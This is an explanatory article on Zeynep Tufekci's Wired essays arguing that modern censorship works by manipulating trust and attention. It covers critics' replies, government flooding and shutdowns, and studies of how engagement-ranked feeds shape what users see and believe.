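# Zeynep Tufekci's Wired essays on free speech and attention, and her later view of generative AI

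## The columns and the ideas behind them

Zeynep Tufekci is a sociologist who studies how digital technology affects protest, politics and public debate. She worked as a programmer before turning to social science, wrote *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017), a book about protest movements that organize online, and later became a professor at Princeton University and a columnist for The New York Times. In the late 2010s she also wrote a column for Wired. Its best-known installment is *It's the (Democracy-Poisoning) Golden Age of Free Speech*, from January 2018. Its thesis, quoted in NextDraft's *Say It Ain't So*, is that the most effective censorship today works by "meddling with trust and attention, not muzzling speech itself". On this view, a person can be free to publish anything and still be silenced in practice, because nobody notices or believes the message.

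### The Wired columns

The free speech essay is also the earliest of the columns with a confirmed date. Tufekci made her 2017 arguments in her book and on a public panel. The Berkman Klein Center, the Harvard research center where she was a faculty associate, lists seven later columns on its page *Zeynep Tufekci*, each with a date and a one-line summary. *Zeynep Tufekci offers insights in Wired and Scientific American*, a notice from the School of Information and Library Science at UNC, her university at the time, describes another column, on small online payments. The notice is undated but also covers a Vox article from late December 2018, so the column probably appeared that winter.

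| Date | Column | Thesis, as summarized or excerpted elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | *It's the (Democracy-Poisoning) Golden Age of Free Speech* | Censors now get further by manipulating trust and attention than by silencing speakers. |
| April 2018 | *Why Zuckerberg's 14-Year Apology Tour Hasn't Fixed Facebook* | Mark Zuckerberg's repeated apologies have not repaired the company. |
| December 17, 2018 | *Yes, Big Platforms Could Change Their Business Models* | Facebook, Google and Twitter share one increasingly harmful business model and could adopt another. |
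| Probably winter 2018–19 | *Shouldn't We All Have Seamless Micropayments by Now?* | An easy way to pay small sums online could reward creators and protect privacy. |
| February 18, 2019 | *The Imperfect Truth About Finding Facts in a World of Fakes* | Fakery now arrives from every side, in quantities that overwhelm people. |
| March 25, 2019 | *Machines Shouldn't Have to Spy on Us to Learn* | Society should be able to expand the benefits of machine learning and still protect privacy. |
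| April 22, 2019 | *How Recommendation Algorithms Run the World* | Companies have found particular and imperfect ways to decide what people watch and read. |
| May 20, 2019 | *We Are Tenants on Our Own Devices* | "Smart" technology gives companies significant control over things their customers own. |
| August 20, 2019 | *Altruism Still Fuels the Web. Businesses Love to Exploit It.* | People are not universally selfish, but many of their institutions act selfishly. |
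| September 24, 2019 | *All I Ever Wanted Was a One-Trick Pony* | People need devices with fewer distractions. |
| 2019, month uncertain | *The Internet Has Made Dupes—and Cynics—of Us All* | Online fraud and fakery have produced a low-trust society. |

The last entry's date is uncertain. An index kept by the Social Science Research Council lists Tufekci (2019), *The Internet Has Made Dupes—and Cynics—of Us All*, under September 25, 2019, one day after the date the Berkman Klein Center gives for a different column. Tufekci published about one column a month, so two on consecutive days would be odd, and the Center lists nothing for June or July. September 25 may well be the day the Council added the column to its index.

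This column covers the "trust" half of the thesis about trust and attention. According to the passages excerpted in Boing Boing, people in a low-trust society expect to be cheated and to have no fair way to get redress. Markets work badly there, and credit is hard to find. Tufekci also worries that people worn out by such conditions may welcome a ruler who imposes order. She sees a mild version of this online, where users cheer when Apple or Google cracks down on fraud. But a user barred by mistake can do little more than fill out forms and look for a personal contact inside the company.

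### The public sphere and the scarcity of attention

The public sphere means the places and media where citizens learn about and debate common affairs. The German social theorist Jürgen Habermas made the idea famous with a history of European coffeehouses and salons, where people who were not family discussed the news. Tufekci accepts the idea but stresses that power and technology have always decided who gets in. Her grandmother could not have entered a Turkish coffeehouse, since those admitted only men. As a girl, she won a scholarship to an elite school in Istanbul, along with dozens of others from around the country. Almost all of them failed Turkish, their native language, because Turkey had no mass media yet to spread a standard version and each girl spoke the dialect of her own town.

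Tufekci's term "networked public sphere" covers public squares, newspapers and television as well as social media. A handful of companies own much of that space. In FRONTLINE's interview *Zeynep Tufekci*, recorded in May 2018, she compared Facebook to a shopping mall, which feels like a public street but where the owner can stop people from handing out leaflets.

The other idea is attention scarcity, in which information is plentiful but people have limited time and focus to take it in. Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) traces it to "Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World", a 1971 essay by Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics. Simon argued that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it. Their attention does not grow with the supply of information, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention",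 and people need some way to divide their attention among too many sources.

Simon was writing about the design of organizations, but the same reasoning applied to politics changes what a censor has to do. Censors used to rely on choke points, where controlling a few people or machines was enough to stop a message. Tufekci gives an example from the Turkish coup of 1960. The officers had seized the country's radio station, but it was due to broadcast a big soccer match within days, and the announcer might speak against them. They let the broadcast go ahead with five guns pointed at him. After the next major coup, in 1980, Tufekci grew up with one television channel and one FM station, so whoever controlled them also had the audience. She learned many basic facts of Turkish history only when the internet arrived in the 1990s.

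Once almost anyone can publish, being able to speak no longer ensures being heard. Tufekci therefore redefines censorship as the denial of attention, whether by blocking or by other means. She describes a chain that runs from information to the will to act, then to protest, and finally to a lasting movement. She argues that a modern government can leave the information alone and weaken the will to act, so that people who know the facts are too confused or resigned to do anything about them. Taken literally, her definition would cover a protest that loses the day's headlines to a royal wedding. The loss of attention should count as censorship only if someone causes it deliberately, as the governments in her main examples do.

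### How the Arab Spring shaped the argument

Tufekci had earlier been optimistic about social media. The summary of her August 2011 essay for MIT Technology Review called it "a potent tool for change", and she had good reasons to think so. In Tunisia, she told FRONTLINE, the government had dealt with an earlier protest in a mining town by isolating the town, censoring the news and waiting. When protests broke out again in late 2010, activists who had found one another online over several years kept spreading the news, and the president fled.

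Tufekci explains the Egyptian uprising with what social scientists call pluralistic ignorance, the mistaken belief that one is alone in one's views when many others privately share them. Dictatorships benefit from that belief, and a Facebook page can dispel it. Wael Ghonim, an Egyptian employee of Google, set up such a page after police killed a young man, Khaled Said, and used it to invite people to Cairo's Tahrir Square on January 25, 2011. An activist whom Tufekci calls Ali had protested there on the same date in earlier years with a few hundred others, surrounded by rows of riot police. This time thousands came, and Ali told her that they were not just friends but "your Facebook friends."

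She also surveyed more than a thousand participants in the Tahrir protests and found that people with a presence on social media were much more likely to have come on the first day. This supports her account of how the protest started. But everyone in the sample had joined the protests, so the survey cannot show how social media users compared with Egyptians who stayed at home.

Tufekci's clearest case for putting attention before information was President Hosni Mubarak's decision to cut off the internet and mobile phones. The shutdown restricted the flow of information out of Egypt but greatly increased the world's attention to it. The protest was in the country's best-known square, so there was little left to hide, and families who could no longer phone their children went to Tahrir to look for them. One internet provider, which mainly served government offices and large companies, stayed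 up, and a protester who lived nearby happened to subscribe to it. Foreign journalists wrote about the blackout after losing contact with people they had followed on Twitter for days.

The military council that replaced Mubarak did not repeat his mistake. In MIT Technology Review's *How social media took us from Tahrir Square to Donald Trump* (2018), Tufekci recalls that the council promptly opened a Facebook page and issued its communiqués only there. She writes that "power always learns, and powerful tools always fall into its hands." Within a few years, government supporters were harassing dissidents on the platforms the dissidents had once had to themselves.

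Hong Kong in 2014 is a quieter example. After police tear gas brought large numbers of students into the streets, the authorities mostly held back. They left the internet on, waited for weeks, and met little resistance when they cleared the site in late November. Tufekci thinks the government deliberately avoided confrontations that would have drawn the world's attention. Her reading is plausible, but she infers the strategy from the course of events, and she also reports bitter quarrels among the protesters that could have weakened the movement anyway.

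The other half of the book deals with those quarrels. Online tools let a movement gather a huge crowd without the years of dull organizing that used to come first, when activists also learned to make decisions together. Tufekci compares the internet to the Sherpas who help inexperienced climbers up Everest. The climbers get high on the mountain with that help, but they lack the skills they need when the weather turns. So the movements she studied had weaknesses of their own, apart from anything their opponents did to influence what people paid attention to.

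In the 2018 essay she extends the account to the United States and draws five lessons:

- Weaker gatekeepers, such as newspapers and universities, let dissidents speak but leave them in a public sphere too noisy for them to have much effect. People who want change must persuade others that something is wrong and that a remedy exists, while their opponents often need only "muddy the waters".
- The platforms that took over as gatekeepers make money by keeping people on the site, and outrage serves that purpose well.
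- The collapse of local newspapers left an opening for Russian operatives, who posed as local American news outlets.
- People do meet opposing views online, probably more than they do offline. They meet them as fans in a stadium hear the other side's chants, surrounded by their own team, and the encounter hardens them.
- American security agencies assumed that they could exploit weak digital security better than any rival. Hackers then took Democratic Party emails in 2016, and the leaks filled the news with mostly irrelevant material. Tufekci calls this a censorship campaign, although nobody deleted a word.

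She blames technology for only part of this. The Iraq war, the 2008 financial crash and decades of flat wages had already destroyed much of the public's trust, and she writes that digital connectivity supplied a spark where "the kindling was already everywhere". This concession makes the essay more believable, but it also makes the central claim harder to test, because the essay gives no way to tell how much of the damage would have happened without the platforms.

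### Tim Wu and the First Amendment

On May 1, 2017, around the time her book came out, Tufekci appeared at Columbia University with Tim Wu, a law professor there and the author of *The Attention Merchants*, a history of the advertising business. *A Look at Government Censorship in the Age of Facebook* (Roberts, 2017) reports that she told the audience that people can nearly always get around a technical block, and that governments now disempower them through "too much information and distraction". She said activists in Turkey had internet access but complained that false stories made it impossible to share anything reliable. She also warned that campaigns could spread misinformation through personalized advertisements, which opponents never see and so cannot easily rebut. Wu blamed the technology less than a business that pays publishers for clicks whether or not a story is true. Both conceded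 that they had no legal remedy for what Facebook does to attention.

Roberts found them one-sided. He pointed out that he and many others had discovered Tufekci's ideas through Twitter, and that without social media she might have had little influence beyond her classroom. His criticism may be fair to the panel but is less fair to her work as a whole. Much of the book describes what protesters gained from these tools, and a year later she told FRONTLINE that the early optimism "was not unwarranted".

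Wu turned his side of the discussion into a legal argument in *Is the First Amendment Obsolete?*. The essay opened a series from Columbia's Knight First Amendment Institute in September 2017, as Balkinization's *Introducing Emerging Threats Essays* (2017) announced. The Michigan Law Review published the essay the following year, with a note in which Wu credits Tufekci as the person "who pioneered the recognition of new forms of censorship".

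The First Amendment forbids Congress to abridge the freedom of speech, but Wu points out that it had almost no effect for more than a century. Its modern meaning grew out of the federal government's prosecution of people who opposed the First World War. Judges who came to regret those prosecutions built a doctrine to prevent them. Wu says the doctrine rests on the assumptions that few people will speak on any given issue, that listeners have time to hear those who do, and that the main danger is a government punishing speakers. He thinks all three have failed. It is now easy to speak to the public, companies compete for every minute of the listener's day, and those who want to control speech can leave the speaker free and instead send mobs after him or bury what he said (a tactic called flooding).

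Wu's own account of the history weakens the contrast between then and now. Alongside the prosecutions, the wartime government ran a propaganda agency with more than 150,000 employees, which supplied newspapers with material and pressed them to run it. Wu suspects that this campaign, which the courts never examined, limited debate more than the arrests did. If he is right, governments were already drowning out dissent when speech was supposedly scarce. On that view, the internet made the method much cheaper and opened it to private groups and foreign states. That is a smaller change than the essay's title suggests, but still a serious one for the law.

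Wu and Tufekci also disagree about the "filter bubble", in which platforms show people only what suits their existing interests. Wu counts it among the causes of attention scarcity. Tufekci writes in her 2018 essay that the claim "isn't completely true" and blames group loyalty instead. Showing people more varied opinions would help if the problem is a filter bubble, but might intensify the conflict if the problem is group loyalty.

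Wu is tentative about remedies. The First Amendment restrains only the state, so a private mob does not violate it. He suggests that courts might hold officials responsible for encouraging or funding such a mob to punish their critics. He also imagines new statutes, such as one barring major platforms from taking foreign governments' money for material meant to sway American elections. Opponents would probably challenge such a law under the First Amendment, so Wu thinks the doctrine may first have to change what it allows legislatures to do.

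## How speech is suppressed without being banned

Tufekci's January 2018 essay opens with a soccer announcer held at gunpoint after the Turkish coup of 1960. Turkey was playing Scotland, and canceling the match might have set off a protest. The broadcast lasted two hours and 45 minutes, and the officers had only one man to threaten. The economist David Henderson quotes the opening in a critical post at Econlib, an economics website.

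Cheap publishing means censors can no longer block speech by controlling a few gatekeepers. During the protests in Ferguson, Missouri, in August 2014, a man named Mustafa Hussein streamed live video and reportedly drew an audience about as large as CNN's for a short time. Tufekci argues that censors have no obvious target when anyone can open a Twitter account in seconds, and she calls their old playbook "all but obsolete". But a censor who cannot reach every speaker can still target the audience's limited attention. In a passage quoted by the First Amendment Coalition, a free speech group, Tufekci says that laws, journalistic codes, watchdogs and mass education all developed when blocking speech meant controlling a few gatekeepers, and she thinks they are no longer enough.

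### Four tactics

Tufekci names four methods that serve the same purpose as the old censorship, and she writes that they "usually don't break any laws". Each is usually legal for a different reason.

Most participants in a harassment campaign are private users. Some campaigns have an organizer, while others are driven only by shared outrage. The target still has the right to post but can no longer do so safely, a cost Tufekci calls "unbearable and disproportionate". As Wu pointed out, a private mob does not violate the First Amendment. Threats are crimes, but a thousand insulting messages may not include one that a prosecutor could charge.

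The kind of disinformation Tufekci has in mind is meant to discredit reliable sources. For example, Russian operatives posed as local American news outlets. A real newspaper can keep printing, but its readers stop believing it. American law punishes some lies, such as fraud and defamation, but not most false statements about public affairs.

Anyone who controls a large number of automated accounts, whether a government, a political party or a teenager, can use them to distract people from a subject. The accounts post jokes, arguments and irrelevant material until people no longer see the original subject. This is hard to classify legally as censorship because the operator has only added speech.

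In a timed leak, hackers steal private documents and release them in batches, so that each batch becomes a new story and crowds out other news. The break-in is a crime against the computer's owner, but the First Amendment protects journalists' freedom to report on the documents, so this tactic works best where the press is free.

Tufekci treats platform bans differently. When Twitter expelled the far-right troll Tim Gionet, known as "Baked Alaska", many people saw it as old-fashioned censorship. She replies that anyone can still read him elsewhere and that Twitter took away only attention. She calls the ban a display of immense platform power, but not technically an infringement of free speech. She is right about the law, but her view is hard to reconcile with her own definition of censorship, which includes denying someone attention. To distinguish Gionet's ban from a campaign against a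 dissident, she needs a further test, such as who is acting and why.

### Audiences that nobody else can see

A familiar American answer to bad speech is more speech, an idea Tufekci traces to the Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis. It assumes that a reply can reach the people who heard the original. On a platform that uses personal data to build a separate feed for each user, two neighbors may get different political messages. A candidate who learns of a message attacking her cannot tell who received it, though the company has the records, and she cannot send her answer to the same people. Tufekci asks, "Who is being shown what? How much? Why?" in a passage that Brettworks' *Resonant Thoughts* quotes, and she answers that outsiders have little idea.

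Tufekci does not want the old arrangement back. The people who put out the evening news lived and worked within a few blocks of one another in Manhattan and Washington, and outsiders rarely got past them. To get coverage that was hard to ignore, civil rights leaders had to send schoolchildren to march in Birmingham, Alabama, where police brutalized people in front of the cameras. But she thinks society has lost the common view it had then, when political actors could at least see roughly what everyone else was seeing.

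*An Avalanche of Speech Can Bury Democracy* (Tufekci, 2018), a September essay for Politico Magazine, describes how people respond to more claims and counterclaims than they can weigh. They look at what their peers believe and cheer along, so a bogus story becomes accepted wisdom because one friend after another has shared it. Tufekci writes that people would be alarmed to see books burning in the street, but the glut of speech merely exhausts them. An important fact can also get lost among trivia that nobody posted in order to hide it. The Politico essay's complaint is therefore broader than the Wired essay's, because it covers damage that need not involve a censor.

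### Free speech as a means

Tufekci's case depends on seeing free speech as a means to other goals. In her Wired essay she calls it an important democratic value but not the only one, and says the liberal tradition usually understands it as "a necessary condition" for an informed public, rational debate, accountable power and lively communities. If people treat it as an end in itself, she argues, others can thwart everything it is supposed to deliver. The connectivity that helped Egyptian dissidents also helps white supremacists assemble, and it gave radical monks in Myanmar better tools for inciting ethnic cleansing.

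If Tufekci is right that free speech is meant to produce an informed public, and is necessary for one, then a country that has free speech but no informed public is missing something else. That is a good reason to look for what is missing, perhaps in how platforms distribute attention, but no reason to cut back speech, because on her own premise the public cannot be informed without it. Her argument supports the conclusion that the right to speak is not enough. At one point she claims much more, that the new conditions invalidate "much of what we think about free speech", legally and ethically as well as conceptually. That does not follow, because the legal rule against punishing speakers exists partly to keep them out of jail, and it can do that even when the public is badly informed.

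The argument also relies on the factual premise that speech now serves these purposes badly. When a reader of Henderson's post asked for numbers showing that people are more misled than earlier generations were, Henderson agreed that the evidence seemed anecdotal or speculative. In a passage quoted by Longreads, Tufekci grants that no public sphere ever met the ideal conditions, but says that earlier ones had "ideals to fail from", while the systems that rank posts for engagement have none. This comparison is about aims, so it neither requires nor provides proof of a decline.

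Brian Doherty rejects the premise in *Wired Thinks Free Speech Has Been Tried and Failed*, a February 2018 reply in the libertarian magazine Reason. He argues that John Locke and many of his followers saw speech as a right that people have because they are autonomous individuals, whatever the consequences. He adds that Tufekci gives an incomplete account of John Stuart Mill, whom she credits with the idea that a marketplace of ideas will elevate the truth. Mill also thought that grappling with error keeps the mind active, and that people don't really understand a belief until they have met the best arguments against it.

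If Doherty is right, no amount of fake news can count against the right to speak. But someone who believes that right is unconditional can still object to how a company collects data and sells attention, so less of Tufekci's program depends on the premise than Doherty supposes.

### Flooding in China

The best evidence that a government drowns out speech comes from a leak. For years, most journalists and scholars believed that China's secret online commenters, nicknamed the "50c party" after a rumored fee of 50 Chinese cents per post, spent their time arguing with critics of the government. King, Pan and Roberts tested this belief in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* (2017), using an archive that an anonymous blogger had released in December 2014. The archive held two years of email from the Internet Propaganda Office of Zhanggong, a district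 of fewer than half a million people in Jiangxi province. Commenters had sent the office copies of their posts to claim credit for them.

The researchers extracted 43,757 posts. Government offices wrote nearly all of them, and there was no sign of a fee or of bots. In a random sample of 200, not one post argued with a critic or taunted a foreign country. King and colleagues estimated that about 80% of all the posts were cheerleading, such as patriotic slogans and tributes to revolutionary martyrs. The posts came in bursts, with more than 18,000 appearing around the Qingming festival in April, when people honor the dead and officials watch for protests. On the evening of riots in Shanshan, in the Xinjiang region, the district reported that it had produced hundreds of posts on subjects such as local economic development.

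To see whether Zhanggong was typical, the team picked 100 counties at random and looked for accounts with ten or fewer followers that had engaged with the county government's page on Weibo, a service similar to Twitter. About 64% of the posts from those accounts were cheerleading too. The researchers then posed as ordinary users and asked a sample of such account holders, in flattering terms, whether they had experience of "public opinion guidance", the official name for this work. Of those who replied, 59% said yes, as did 57% of the known commenters from the leak and 19% of a comparison group of other users.

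King and colleagues estimate that the Chinese government fabricated 448 million posts in 2013, but their arithmetic is rough. They imply that Jiangxi has about 20 million internet users when they scale from the district to the province, but use 14.68 million when they scale from the province to the country. Applying the district's rate directly to China's 618 million users gives about 328 million posts. They also say the government fabricated about 1 in every 178 posts on commercial sites, but by their own figures it fabricated 212 million of the roughly 80 billion posts on those sites, or about 1 in 380.

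At that ratio, the commenters cannot bury a subject by volume alone. If the method works, it works through timing. King and colleagues documented the attempt to distract people but could not measure how far it succeeded. Their findings fit only one of Tufekci's four tactics, and only partly, because the posts were cheerful and written by people, with no trolling. Since the same propaganda apparatus also deletes posts that might bring people together on the street, the study cannot show whether distraction or deletion is more effective.

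Other governments have adopted similar methods. *An Uncertain Future for the Global Internet* (2025), by the American democracy group Freedom House, rates 72 countries on 21 indicators. The rating for manipulation of online information by governments or other powerful actors has worsened more than any other over 15 years. Freedom House estimates that 70% of internet users live in countries where the authorities deploy progovernment commenters.

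### Shutdowns and arrests

Older methods of censorship persist, however. *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026), a report for the digital rights group Access Now, counts at least 313 internet shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. Conflict led to 125 of the shutdowns and protests to 64. Some of the longer-term rise may reflect better detection, since the coalition that documents shutdowns has grown from about 70 organizations in 2016 to more than 366. The count also leaves out duration, and some shutdowns now last for weeks. *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026), the latest Freedom House survey, describes a near-total blackout of 20 days in Iran in January 2026 and another of roughly 88 days that began in February. Iran also imprisoned around 50,000 people during the January protests, some of them only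 for what they had posted.

Arrests are common well beyond Iran. Between June 2024 and May 2025, authorities in at least 57 of the 72 countries Freedom House then covered, a record number, arrested or imprisoned people for what they said online about political, social or religious matters. The 2026 survey covers only 38 countries, so it offers no comparable count. Citing that survey, Hendrix and Jahangir (2026) report in *Age Checks, AI Regulation and Censorship Put Internet Freedom Under Pressure* that just 9.1% of the world's internet users live in countries rated free.

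Governments have also been rebuilding choke points. Someone with a phone can reach an audience without a radio station but still needs a network. In 2018, the year of Tufekci's essay, Russia tried and failed to block the messaging service Telegram. By 2022 it had the technology and laws to block foreign social media and independent news sites much more effectively. In 2025, Kyrgyzstan ordered every internet provider to send its international traffic through one state-run company.

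So "all but obsolete" was wrong as a description of the world. It fits the United States better, where a government would have to get past the courts to jail its critics. Tufekci's claim that manipulating attention is the most effective form of censorship may still be true, because counting shutdowns does not show whether they worked, and Mubarak's backfired. But governments that employ large numbers of commenters still cut off the internet in a crisis despite the disruption, presumably because they do not trust distraction to be enough.

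### The libertarian objections

Doherty and Henderson both think that Tufekci has taken ordinary features of free debate and called them censorship. Censorship means forbidding speech, and Doherty points out that no defender of free speech thought a guaranteed audience was necessary. Long before Facebook, political campaigns sent targeted mail that their opponents could not see. Henderson compares such hidden messages to conversations in other people's living rooms, which outsiders have never been able to join uninvited. His own Facebook friends respond warmly to his posts about cats but choose to ignore his posts on economics, which they can see. If that counted as suppression, the only cure would be to override listeners' choices.

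The direct mail example weakens her claim that everyone used to see more or less the same things. The example of the cats does less damage to her argument, because Henderson's friends know who is writing and decide for themselves, whereas a reader in Zhanggong who took an official's post for a neighbor's opinion was choosing on false information. In a harassment campaign, the speaker gives up, even though the listeners may want to go on listening. Doherty replies that the state can punish acts such as SWATting, a false emergency call that sends armed police to someone's home, without restricting speech as such. Tufekci could accept that, since she lists harassment among the matters for public decision. The remaining dispute is partly about the word "censorship". Tufekci groups these tactics with censorship because they serve the same purpose, while her critics reserve the term for coercion.

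Henderson and Doherty also object to the remedy. Tufekci ends by saying that the choices ahead are "deeply political decisions", too important to leave to Mark Zuckerberg. Henderson takes this to mean government intervention and, almost certainly, censorship. Doherty recalls Supreme Court cases from 1925 to 1931 in which states had prosecuted people for publishing a left-wing manifesto, helping to found a communist party and displaying a red flag. He warns that whoever writes the new rules may not share Wired's politics.

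Several recent cases support this warning. Ethiopia has used a 2020 law on hate speech and disinformation to detain independent journalists, according to Freedom House, and officials in Kyrgyzstan have used a law against false information to seek the removal of reports that opposition politicians had been tortured. Vesteinsson describes a law against AI-made disinformation in the Mexican state of San Luis Potosí. The law exempts journalism, but in May 2026 the authorities used it to arrest two online journalists, apparently for reporting on a video in which a gang accused the governor of corruption. The governor said the video was AI-generated.

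But Tufekci did not propose a law of that kind. She listed surveillance, the channeling of attention, harassment, data collection and automated decisions as subjects for public decision, and her precedents are rules on lead paint, tenants' privacy and what phone companies may learn about their customers. Her record doesn't suggest that she favors deleting content, either. She told FRONTLINE that she had spent hours at a time asking contacts at the platforms to restore activists' pages that the companies had removed without explanation. One Egyptian dissident lost a post documenting police brutality to an unexplained copyright notice. When her contacts asked whether she wanted them to become "the minister of truth", she urged them to hire many more people who knew the languages and politics of the countries they served. That would reduce mistakes, but it doesn't settle who should decide the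 hard cases.

The channeling of attention is the item on Tufekci's list that should worry a libertarian. A limit on data collection applies regardless of what a post says, but a rule about which posts a platform may promote could easily become a rule about opinions. If denying attention is censorship, as she defines it, then a government that orders a platform to bury a post is censoring it, even though the post stays up. To be consistent, she would have to favor rules that govern only how platforms gather data and rank posts, regardless of what the posts say.

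## How ranking and advertising direct attention

In the January 2018 Wired essay, Tufekci describes the companies that increasingly stand in for the public sphere as "ad brokers". They need data about people's behavior to sell targeted advertising, and they also use it to rank posts so that people stay longer and see more advertisements. In her view, the posts that hold people best offer novelty, a sense of belonging or outrage at an enemy. Her argument about democracy also assumes that what people see changes what they believe or how they feel about one another. The evidence is much stronger for some parts of this argument than for others.

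### Selling attention

Newspapers and television also depended on advertising, but everyone who opened the paper saw the same advertisement. Tufekci told FRONTLINE that the older advertising was like hitting people over the head with a baseball bat, while Facebook's is like a scalpel. Facebook sells access to the people its data describe, not the data itself. A campaign can upload a list of 1,000 supporters to a tool called Lookalike Audiences, and Facebook's software will look for similar people in, say, Michigan.

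She first warned about this in 2012, in a New York Times article on Barack Obama's reelection campaign, which many people were praising for its use of data. A senior member of the campaign told her that Republicans, who rejected climate science, would never be able to hire the data scientists they needed. By her account, Donald Trump's 2016 campaign did lack such people, but it was a paying customer of Facebook, which did the work for it. She doubts that Cambridge Analytica, the consulting firm that obtained millions of users' data, could do what it advertised, but she thinks Facebook itself offers what people feared from that firm.

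The software behind this learns patterns from examples instead of following written instructions, so more data generally makes it more accurate. That gives Facebook a reason to follow people around the web, buy records from data brokers and build "shadow profiles" of people who never joined. The April 2018 Wired column, as excerpted in Pixel Envy's *Mark Zuckerberg's Fourteen-Year Apology Tour*, calls the result "a regime of one-sided, highly profitable surveillance". Users cannot take their network of friends to a competitor, and Facebook has tended to copy or buy competitors that grew.

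In her TED talk *We're building a dystopia just to make people click on ads*, Tufekci (2017) argued that the algorithms built to sell things also organize people's access to political information. The Scholarly Kitchen (2018), a blog about academic publishing, reports one of her examples of where this could lead: advertising trips to Las Vegas to people with bipolar disorder just as they enter a manic phase.

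### How a ranking score works

A Facebook user with 200 friends might have 1,000 posts waiting and look at only the first 10 or 20. Facebook wants to show the posts that will keep that user on the site, but *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* points out that "keep people entertained" is too vague a goal for choosing between two posts. Engagement ranking instead uses things a computer can predict, such as whether the user will click, comment, share or keep watching. In April 2023, Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of engagement for each tweet, including whether the user would reply to it or stay on it for at least two minutes.

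A simple version multiplies each predicted probability by a weight and adds up the results. The posts, probabilities and weights below are invented.

| Post | Chance of a like (weight 1) | Chance of a comment (weight 15) | Chance of a share (weight 30) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a friend's new puppy | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.30 = 0.55 |
| B: an attack on the school board | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.04 + 0.75 + 0.60 = 1.39 |

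Post B ranks first, although the user is less than half as likely to like it. If all three weights were 1, the puppy post would narrowly rank first, by 0.12 to 0.11. The company can produce this result without preferring quarrels, because it weights a comment as heavily as 15 likes and the formula counts insults and congratulations equally.

Tufekci's best example of how ranking weights affect what people see comes from the Ferguson protests in August 2014. Her Twitter feed, which had no ranking algorithm until 2016, was full of posts about them, while Facebook showed her babies, engagements and the Ice Bucket Challenge, in which people poured ice water over themselves for charity. When she managed to turn off Facebook's ranking algorithm, she found that her friends there had been writing about Ferguson all along. She thinks Facebook ranked the charity videos higher because they were easy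 to like and people tagged their friends in them.

This was one person's feed, but it shows that ranking can hide a subject without anyone intending it. It also fits poorly with the claim about outrage, since an infuriating story was ranked below a cheerful one. Engagement ranking favors whatever produces the reactions a company has chosen to count, which may be infuriating posts on one platform and cheerful ones on another.

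### What ranking amplifies

Algorithmic amplification is the reach that a ranking system gives a post beyond what a neutral order would give. Researchers usually treat reverse-chronological order, with the newest posts from followed accounts first, as neutral. They can then compare the ranked and chronological feeds for the same person, which removes the objection that people see angry posts because they follow angry accounts.

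*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared ranked and chronological tweets for 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers retrieved the ten newest from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in a random order. The ranked tweets expressed 0.47 standard deviations (SD) more anger, or about half the typical spread between tweets. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, each by 0.24 SD. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75 SD.

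The researchers also asked whether people wanted to see such tweets. According to Mathew Ingram in the Columbia Journalism Review, Tufekci has compared YouTube to a restaurant whose managers tell the health department that they merely serve what people want. The Twitter results only partly supported that defense. Participants liked the ranked tweets very slightly better overall (0.06 SD), but they wanted the ranked political tweets less than the chronological ones (0.18 SD). The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole, and the study covered one month on one platform.

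*Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) drew on a long-running experiment in which Twitter kept nearly two million daily active accounts on a chronological feed. In six of the seven countries studied, the algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left. The study predates Elon Musk's purchase of the company, and it concerns which side gains from amplification, not whether the posts are divisive.

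In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) compared the first 100 posts in chronological and algorithmic feeds in the summer of 2023, around the time Twitter became X. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the algorithmic one, while the share of liberal posts barely changed. The largest shift was away from news organizations, which supplied 26.7% of the posts in the chronological feed and 11.3% in the algorithmic one. Entertainment accounts gained the most, and political activists also gained. For someone worried about an informed public, the loss of more than half the news may matter more than the small increase in conservative posts.

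In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) found that people who switched to a chronological Facebook feed saw less uncivil content, as Tufekci would predict, but more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. Facebook's ranking had therefore been reducing both. Amplification of hostile political posts is well established for Twitter in 2023, but it does not extend to every kind of bad content or every platform.

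### Whether feeds change minds

During the 2020 American election, Guess and colleagues worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, to move a sample of consenting users from the default feeds to chronological ones for three months. These users spent substantially less time on the platforms, which supports the commercial part of Tufekci's chain. But the researchers detected no significant change in political knowledge, polarization over issues, or affective polarization (dislike of the other party's supporters). *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024), a study that put Twitter users on each kind of timeline for a week, also reports that changing the feed affected attitudes less than behavior.

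This evidence against the last link is weaker than it appeared for the first few years, because an experiment that turns an algorithm off cannot show how the algorithm affected people when they first encountered it. Gauthier and colleagues could test the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off, because X let users choose their feed and about a quarter of the participants were already using the chronological one. They randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to one feed or the other for about seven weeks.

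Turning the algorithm on moved people's attitudes on policy and current events to the right by 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21), while turning it off had no measurable effect on their politics. People who switched to the algorithmic feed were 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable. Their party loyalty and dislike of the other party did not change.

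The researchers think the two directions differ because of whom people follow. New users of the algorithmic feed began following conservative activists it had shown them, and people who left that feed kept following the accounts they already had. If the researchers are right, the Meta result is weaker evidence than it seemed, because a chronological feed still shows posts from accounts that an algorithm may have helped people find.

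This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for the effect comes from the 1,206 participants who started on the chronological feed. They had deliberately avoided the default and may differ from other users in unmeasured ways. Republicans and independents also appear to account for nearly all of the change.

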